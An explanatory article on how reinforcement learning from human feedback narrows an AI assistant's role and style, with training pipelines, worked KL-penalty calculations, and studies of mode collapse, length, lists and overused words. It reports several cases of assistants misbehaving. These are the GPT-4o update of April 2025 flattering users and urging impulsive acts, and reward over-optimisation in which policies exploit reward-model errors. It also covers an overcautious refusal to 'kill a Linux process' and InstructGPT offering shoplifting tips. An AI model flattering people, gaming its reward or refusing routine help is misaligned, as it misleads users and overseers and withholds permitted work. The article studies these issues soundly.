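# How reinforcement learning from human feedback narrows an AI assistant's role and style

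## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what does it narrow?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Developers ask people which of several replies they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Together with related methods, RLHF turns a program that can continue almost any text into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a consistent role and a recognisable style.

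*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares how two OpenAI models responded to the same prompt, which defines the word "serendipity" and ends with the instruction "Use the word in a sentence." GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, wrote three more lines, each a loose definition of serendipity followed by the same instruction, as if it were continuing a vocabulary worksheet. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after training on human judgements, restated the definition and added an example about a woman named Lori who stumbles on the perfect job in a new city. Its answer was 55 words long, while a person OpenAI paid to write a good answer to the prompt wrote a single sentence of 14 words.

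GPT-3 was working normally when it produced the worksheet. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour, reporting that if GPT-3 were asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well respond with phrases similar to the request.

### Tokens, pretraining and the base model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 of them in Meta's early Llama models). Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the picked tokens.

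Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the documents in a huge corpus as probable as possible. The result is a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an "objective mismatch", because pretraining rewards a good fit to the statistics of text, while a user wants a task done. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or just as easily by more questions, and nothing in pretraining favours the answer.

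People can still get a base model to do a task by making the prompt look like a document in which the answer comes next, for instance by starting it with a few solved examples. Writing a good prefix of this kind takes some skill. Two of the OpenAI researchers spent an hour each competing to find the best one for GPT-3, and the team used the winning prefix as a baseline. Post-training, which is all the training developers use to turn a base model into an assistant, makes the prefix unnecessary.

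### The classic pipeline

The method is older than chat assistants. Ouyang and colleagues recount that Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers then applied it to language, first to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues set out most of the procedure that OpenAI later used to train InstructGPT to handle whatever its customers asked for. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its commercial interface in January 2022.

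OpenAI began the 2022 version by choosing about 40 contractors through a screening test and collecting prompts, mostly from customers trying out an earlier model. Nearly 46 per cent of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12 per cent were open questions and 11 per cent asked for ideas.

The contractors first wrote example replies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such replies, using the same next-token objective as pretraining but much less text, about 13,000 prompts in this case. SFT alone produces something that behaves like an assistant. But because it works by imitation, each example shows the model one acceptable reply without showing which of two acceptable replies people would prefer.

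OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. OpenAI then used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which reply people would prefer. The reward model was a language model with its last layer changed to produce a single score for a prompt and reply instead of probabilities for the next token. Training pushed the preferred reply's score above the rejected one's, and a larger gap meant higher odds that a contractor would choose the preferred reply. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70 per cent of the time, so the score captured most of the preferences that the contractors shared.

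The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model is now called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. The training program draws a prompt, the policy writes a reply, and the reward model scores it without a person reading it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes replies more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse. Because the reward model is only an approximation, optimizing the policy too strongly for its score can produce replies that score well but read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the policy moves away from the SFT model it started from.

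This step can only reward replies that the policy actually writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied the process in a small, controlled setting and found that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. The rewards in that study came from automatic checks of correctness, but the constraint applies equally to rewards learned from people. It is also the best reason for calling the process narrowing, because training mostly moves probability towards some of the things the base model could already have written and away from the rest. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI similarly suggests that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, citing the fact that the extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computation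 and data of pretraining.

The effect on human ratings was still large. Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a good prefix. Many of the prompts came from people who were already using an instruction-following model, which could have favoured InstructGPT, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. These results are solid evidence of which replies people like, but they don't show that the small model knew more than the large one. The same training also lowered InstructGPT's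 scores on some other benchmarks.

### Role, style and scope

"Narrowing" can mean several things, and a model can be narrow in one way and wide open in another.

The role is the voice the model writes in. A base model can continue a prompt as a worksheet, a novel or an angry forum post, depending on what the prompt resembles, while a tuned model nearly always replies as a helpful assistant. OpenAI's team selected for this role directly by including a box for "Inappropriate for customer assistant" on the form contractors used to rate replies.

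Style covers the length, format, tone and wording of replies, which can vary a lot within the same role. A 14-word reply about serendipity would have served the user as well as the 55-word one. The contractors' instructions can affect style. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before discussing what would happen to the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward epistemic humility. Contractors may have favoured hedged replies, the reward model would have learned that preference, and the policy would have learned to hedge.

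Scope is the set of requests that a deployed assistant is meant to answer. InstructGPT's scope was hardly narrower than GPT-3's, and in practice it was wider. InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, though both made up a tiny share of its tuning data. Training can narrow a model's role without narrowing its scope. For example, when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of other dubious questions instead of answering. InstructGPT acted as an assistant and offered tips, because the team had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training.

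Developers who want a narrower scope have to specify it separately. They can add examples of refusals to the training data, or they can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the deployer that the software places before the user's messages. A bank, for example, might use a system prompt to tell a general assistant to discuss only the bank's own accounts and cards.

### Where human preferences sit in current pipelines

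Developers now combine the three-step recipe of 2022 with other methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that is a good example of what has changed, because its data, code and intermediate versions are all public. Training for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary conversation, also begins with SFT, but on more than two million prompts. Other models wrote many of the replies. For instance, the team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

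The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes DPO as bypassing the reinforcement learning loop of conventional RLHF. The Olmo recipe builds these pairs without contractors ranking the replies. For many pairs, the team took the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually does better. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the replies.

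The team ran a test that helps to explain why this works. They took an early 7-billion-parameter version of their reasoning model and trained it on only the preferred replies, using plain SFT. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO on the same replies paired with worse ones, the average rose to 72.9. The preferred replies were no longer good enough for the model to improve by copying them, but it could still learn from how they differed from worse ones.

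The final stage is reinforcement learning with a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, each reply gets a score, and training raises the probability of those that beat the group's average. Most of the scores are verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of correctness instead of human preference. *Tülu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe from the same line of work, introduced the method as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, a program has to pass a set of tests, and a reply to a prompt with explicit constraints has to satisfy them all. Open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so another language model scores each reply between 0 and 1. The Olmo team dropped the KL penalty from this stage and reported no instability as a result.

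Human preference therefore reaches Olmo 3 indirectly, to whatever extent it shaped the models that write and judge the replies. The preference stage still greatly affects how the assistant comes across. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test in which an AI judge compares chat replies, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 21.8 after SFT, 43.3 after DPO and 40.9 after the final stage. On competition mathematics problems it scored 65.1, 79.6 and 87.3, so the verifiable rewards helped much more there than on chat. The two kinds of signal can also conflict. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on prompts with checkable constraints, chat scores fell as constraint scores rose. Adding chat prompts, with replies scored by the AI judge, prevented the loss.

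Other developers still ask people directly which responses they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June of that year, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. It describes post-training as aiming for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution, which is a broader target than the preferences of a group of raters.

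Written rubrics now offer a middle option between human raters and automatic checks. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a question and a reference answer to draft weighted criteria for grading replies. Some criteria are essential, such as a critical fact or a safety check. Others are important or optional, and a further category covers common mistakes. Style ranks low, and brevity is an optional criterion if it is included at all.

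People can also help to train the models that write rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences between long research reports to train models that write a new rubric for each query. With a reward based on human preference alone, the rubrics from two such models identified the report that people preferred 64.6 and 64.8 per cent of the time. Adding rewards for format and for quality as rated by an AI judge raised this only to 65.2 and 65.7 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from the human preference reward. In *EnGRICH* (2026), people write critiques of only some replies. A model learns grading criteria from these critiques, and the criteria then help to train an AI judge on data that has no human critiques.

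### What one can credit to RLHF

Because post-training has many stages, it is often unclear which one caused a given trait. Many studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, and the differences they find reflect post-training as a whole. A difference may come from the example replies, the preference pairs, the verifiable rewards or some interaction among them, so crediting it to RLHF alone would be a guess.

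Some open models let researchers examine each stage of post-training separately. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares Gemma 3 4B only before and after post-training, but it follows OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B stage by stage because their developers released a version after each one. Olmo 3 7B is even more useful because its developers trained one line for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with reinforcement learning but no SFT, all from the same base model. Researchers can therefore check whether a trait appears when a stage is missing.

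Some of a deployed product's behavior may come from outside post-training altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls the chat models of 2023 that people accused of having "too much RLHF". One such model, asked how to kill a Linux process (a routine way to stop a program), declined to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method. The developers' guidelines for selecting data determined the balance between caution and usefulness, the system prompt also influenced the replies, and many chat products run separate safety filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

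## How does a preference reward make replies more alike?

Training on preferences shapes an assistant in its own way, apart from the effects of guidelines, system prompts and filters, and a small calculation can show how. The calculation needs a rule that turns people's choices into scores, and an objective that weighs those scores against staying close to the starting model.

### From choices to scores

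The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe as standard in RLHF. It gives every reply y to a prompt a number r(y), the reward. The chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B then depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

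The chance is 50 per cent with no gap, 73 per cent with a gap of 1, and 88 per cent with a gap of 2. The odds in favour of A are exp(gap), or about 2.7 to 1 for a gap of 1. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Using one scale for everybody affects variety because the reward model can't distinguish a minority taste from noise. Suppose 73 raters in 100 pick a blunt answer and 27 pick a cautious one. They could be two groups with settled tastes, or 100 people who all lean slightly towards bluntness and sometimes choose the other way. The Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 1 between the two answers' scores in both cases.

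### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy p that maximises

J(p) = average reward − β · KL(p, p₀)

where p₀ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the replies that the policy writes. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

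Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because putting any probability on a lower-reward reply reduces the average reward.

With the penalty, the best policy is

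q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log q(y) − β log p₀(y) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective, and the terms in p₀ cancel:

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p, q)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when p equals q. So q is the optimum, and training with this objective pulls the policy towards q.

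Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and q as the posterior. On this reading, preference training updates the probabilities that the starting model assigns to possible replies, and β controls how much weight the evidence gets.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how to block a lost bank card, and the starting model can give only four replies. The starting probabilities and rewards below are invented.

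| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling | 0.40 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.022 |
| Direct | 0.30 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.896 |
| Hedged | 0.20 | 1 | 0.170 | 0.081 |
| Off-topic | 0.10 | −1 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.28 | | 0.87 | 0.39 |

For β = 1, multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward) gives 0.40, 2.22, 0.54 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 3.20, gives the fourth column. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The starting model has an entropy of 1.28 nats, which makes it as varied as a model choosing evenly among 3.6 replies. That number falls to 2.4 at β = 1 and 1.5 at β = 0.5.

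The optimal policy is a compromise between always giving the direct reply and leaving the model unchanged. At β = 1, always giving the direct reply would get a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of 1.20, for a total of 0.80. The unchanged model would score 0.70. The optimal policy scores 1.16, with an average reward of 1.55 and a KL penalty of 0.38 (the rounded figures differ slightly from the total).

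A weak penalty turns a majority preference among raters into near uniformity in the model's replies. The starting model gives the direct reply 1.5 times as often as the hedged one. The direct reply's reward is higher by 1, which means raters prefer it by 2.7 to 1. The optimum multiplies the starting ratio by those odds raised to the power 1/β. The resulting ratio is 4.1 to 1 at β = 1, 11 to 1 at β = 0.5, and about 33,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, although 27 raters in 100 would still pick the hedged reply.

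At β = 0.5, the model would still give the off-topic reply about 740 times in every million answers. A finite reward can greatly reduce a reply's probability but can't make it zero, which is part of why a tuned assistant can still give replies outside its role.

The formula also cannot add new replies. It multiplies starting probabilities, so a reply that starts at zero stays at zero. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the optimum as a tilted version of the starting model that stays "inside the reference's support", meaning the set of replies the starting model could already give. A real language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so the practical limit is whether a reply is common enough to turn up during training, as Clay and colleagues found.

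### Must the training collapse variety?

Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty provides. Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and proves that the regularised optimum gives every possible reply some probability and therefore cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak, because it holds even if a reply appears only seven times in ten thousand.

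In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) asked whether the solution would be varied if training solved the problem perfectly. They found that with common settings it is often not varied at all. If two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by just 0.1, a β of 0.001, which they call commonly used, makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely. "Mode collapse" means that a model concentrates on one or a few of the good answers available to it. Better data or more computing power would not prevent it here, because the collapsed model is the optimal solution to the training objective.

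The other case is equal rewards, which correct answers normally get when rewards are verifiable. The reward then cancels out of the comparison. If the starting model reaches a correct answer by one method 15 times as often as by another, the optimum keeps that ratio whatever the value of β. Calling this collapse seems a little strong, since the correct answers are as varied relative to one another as before, but training also doesn't increase the rarer method's share of correct answers.

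An older explanation is that replies become more alike because of the direction of the KL divergence. Regularised reinforcement learning in effect minimises KL(p, q), the "reverse" direction, which averages over what the policy writes. The policy is therefore penalised little for dropping one of several good answers, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this makes current methods prone to collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the intuition comes from fitting distributions that are too simple, such as a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. A flexible enough model can match both peaks, and then either direction leads to the target. They attribute most of the collapse to the target itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also places the cause outside the KL penalty, in the practice of maximising average reward. The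 KL term only counteracts the resulting pressure towards collapse, and it needs careful tuning.

Experiments are consistent with these two opposing forces. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity kept declining when training had no KL term. Adding one preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

How far replies collapse depends on β, the gaps between rewards, and the starting probabilities, so developers can limit the collapse by changing the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues set a quality threshold and give rarer replies above it a bonus just large enough to make all the good replies equally likely. If the direct and hedged replies in the bank-card example both count as good, raising the hedged reply's reward from 1 to about 2.41 at β = 1 would make them equally likely. In the researchers' tests,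 the method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

A fall in entropy can also be harmless. Some of the drop in the example comes from losing rambling and off-topic answers. For problems with checkable answers, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that a loss of variety matters only among the correct responses. It proposes applying the KL penalty only to those responses, which worked better on mathematics problems than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

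### Raters who prefer the familiar

Suppose now that two replies are equally good. The formula above would leave their ratio alone, but people may not score them equally. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tilt in preference data "typicality bias", and they model it by adding a term to the reward:

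r(y) = true quality + α · log p₀(y)

The probability that a base model gives a text stands in here for how typical the text is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If α is positive, the exponent on the starting model is above 1, which makes common replies commoner and rare ones rarer. Take the four bank-card replies again, pretend that they are all equally good, and let α be half of β, so that the exponent is 1.5. Their probabilities go from 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.47, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.06. Entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.18 nats, with no difference in quality to justify it. A smaller β makes the exponent larger, so the bias does most damage where the penalty is weakest.

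To look for the bias in real ratings, the team took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but the one with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

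This is good evidence that the tilt exists but weaker evidence of its size in training, because the team measured probability per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, and because correctness is only part of quality. A familiar phrasing may be clearer, which is a fair reason to call a reply more helpful. More of the same data wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it. It also found that SFT has no built-in tendency towards sameness and can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its target.

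The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. In the team's illustration, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same one every time (the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged). With verbalized sampling, the user asks for five responses with their probabilities. The reasoning is that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a range of them.

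The table compares this prompt with asking for one reply at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. The automatic score, averaged over several models, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the replies differ more in meaning. Human raters rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
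| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain in automatically measured diversity comes from asking for several replies at once, and for jokes nearly all of it does. The full method has a larger advantage in human ratings, where a plain list hardly helped with stories. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and asking larger models to reason first avoided the loss.

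A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), found that verbalized sampling did about the same as simply asking for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8 per cent with the plain request and about 87 per cent when the prompt also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.4 per cent with the plain request and 93.8 per cent with probabilities. Anyone who wants variety can therefore start by asking for a list. Because such prompts work, we know the tuned model can still produce many of the replies it rarely gives otherwise.

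### When the reward is wrong

The calculations so far assumed that the quality scores were accurate, apart from the tilt towards familiar text. A reward model also makes other mistakes, and the formula amplifies those too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case in which two ordinary replies start with a probability of 49 per cent each and a third starts with 2 per cent. The third is the least acceptable, but a quirk in the reward gives it the highest score. Before training, the reward looks sound because it ranks the two common replies correctly. As the penalty weakens, the rare bad reply becomes more likely.

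Over-optimisation is the name for this effect when further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model that served as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90 per cent of them, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following the curve

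gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. A similar curve described best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The team chose that curve using n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

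Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies drifting away from the kind the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping. This also makes replies more alike, because the same mistaken feature earns reward on every prompt. In this study, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, although the team warned that this result could be sensitive to the settings used.

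Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how far a policy can safely move from its starting point with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats of extra movement. Going much further risks over-optimisation.

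They tested the part of the law about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1 per cent for a straight line. The plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that returns diminish sharply. The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model and left policy training and real people's preferences for later work.

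Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO-style training, where *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from 2022 still fitted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less. But an imperfect reward doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model can score every reply too high by the same amount and still rank them perfectly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour replies that optimisation can find.

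### Where real training departs from the formula

The optimum q assumes that optimisation has finished and that every reply to every prompt can have its own probability. Real runs usually stop well short of that. Many recent runs, including those for the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty, according to Lambert. Without the penalty, the formula taken literally predicts a single top-scoring reply to each prompt, or a tie among several. Actual models remain more varied because training makes limited updates from the policy's own samples. Lambert shows one run without a penalty, on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which the reward climbed over about a million sampled replies while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. In another project, which trained agents to work in a computer terminal, his team found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered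 the reward, and left it out.

Language models also differ from the bank-card example, where one can make the rambling reply less likely without changing anything else. A model computes all its replies to all prompts from the same parameters, so an update that shortens an answer about bank cards may also shorten one about poetry. Korbak and colleagues note that a given model may not even be able to represent q, in which case training can at best find a distribution near it.

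The formula also defines an ideal policy for prompts that training never included, even though the training program has never scored a reply to them. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, criticise earlier theory for plugging an estimated reward into the formula and treating the result as the trained policy. They instead analyse training on n prompts, assuming that the true rewards are known and depend linearly on fixed features of the prompt and reply. Training can recover the ideal policy exactly if the prompts cover all the features, but not from a more limited set of prompts. Under a weaker assumption about coverage, the bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Stopping after T steps of gradient ascent adds a term to the bound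 that shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many steps.

Real chat models don't meet these assumptions exactly, and users send requests that no prompt set covers. The assistant's response to those requests depends on how behaviour rewarded on other prompts generalises through the shared weights, which the reweighting formula can't predict.

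## Which habits of style does it produce, and how much variety is lost?

The reweighting formula explains how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. The habits an assistant picks up depend on what raters and reward models favour, and researchers have tested several likely preferences.

### Length and layout

People often complain that AI replies are too long, broken into lists, full of jargon, flattering or vague. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models that stand in for human raters favour these features. For each feature, the team took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to add more of it, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges chose between the two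 versions, and the team collected three human judgements on each pair.

The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent. A high figure isn't necessarily a mistake, because if 65 people in 100 prefer a list, a reward model that has learned this preference correctly will score the list higher every time. Comparing the models' choices with those of the majority of human judges is a better test. The models went against the majority in only about 15 per cent of pairs on lists, but in more than half on jargon and vagueness. Assistants' heavy use of lists therefore mostly reflects what raters like, while vague or technical replies are more often due to errors in the reward model.

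The data used to train these reward models explains part of the pattern. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two replies had a list, people picked it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they picked it 54.4 per cent of the time. To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the inflated reply was rejected. The models' disagreement with the human majority, averaged over the five features, fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with no real loss on a general test of reward models.

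*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human raters, GPT-4 and top-ranked reward models were biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also suggests that training picks up these habits so readily because changing a reply's format is usually easier than improving its content.

The length of replies also depends on how RLHF is set up. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with standard GRPO doubled the average reply of Qwen3 8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to discourage padding, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the higher score did not depend on longer replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that PPO pushed replies towards the maximum length the model could generate, and that a strict KL penalty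 kept them shorter.

### Overused words

After chat assistants appeared, words such as "delve" suddenly became much more common in scientific papers. To look for the cause, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and counted the words in the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model's text to 124.9 in the Instruct model's, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the real, human-written second halves.

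Some of these increases are accidents of the sample. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar. Preference training, which for Llama 3 meant DPO, is also only one of the differences between Llama Instruct and its base model, so word counts alone can't identify the cause.

Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating step. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out any that contained the best-known AI words. From the rest they picked 30 pairs of nearly equal length, each with one version that used many of the inflated words and one that used few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nearly half failed the checks for attention and reading speed, and excluding them left 4,039 ratings.

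Raters chose the heavy version 52.4 per cent of the time, a very slight preference but too large to attribute to chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the heavy version against the light one by about 2.6. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a preference too weak for any rater to notice can become an obvious verbal tic.

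The result for "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, fits less well. Raters chose the heavy version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained that word, against 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they noticed the pattern only afterwards. They also leave open why raters like the other words. Raters tend to be young and may favour words that, like most of these, were already becoming more popular, or people skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

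### Agreement, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

To test for sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more flattering reply about half the time, and the reward models behaved similarly. The commercial models used as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge may therefore train on a stronger preference for flattery than people have.

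In the best-known case of sycophancy, the feedback came from real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

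OpenAI released a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's checks before the launch had missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update in a comparison test liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. The comparison test was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured much the same immediate approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term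 satisfaction more weight. It is uncertain how much of the change came from the buttons, since OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates their effect from that of the other changes.

### How much variety goes

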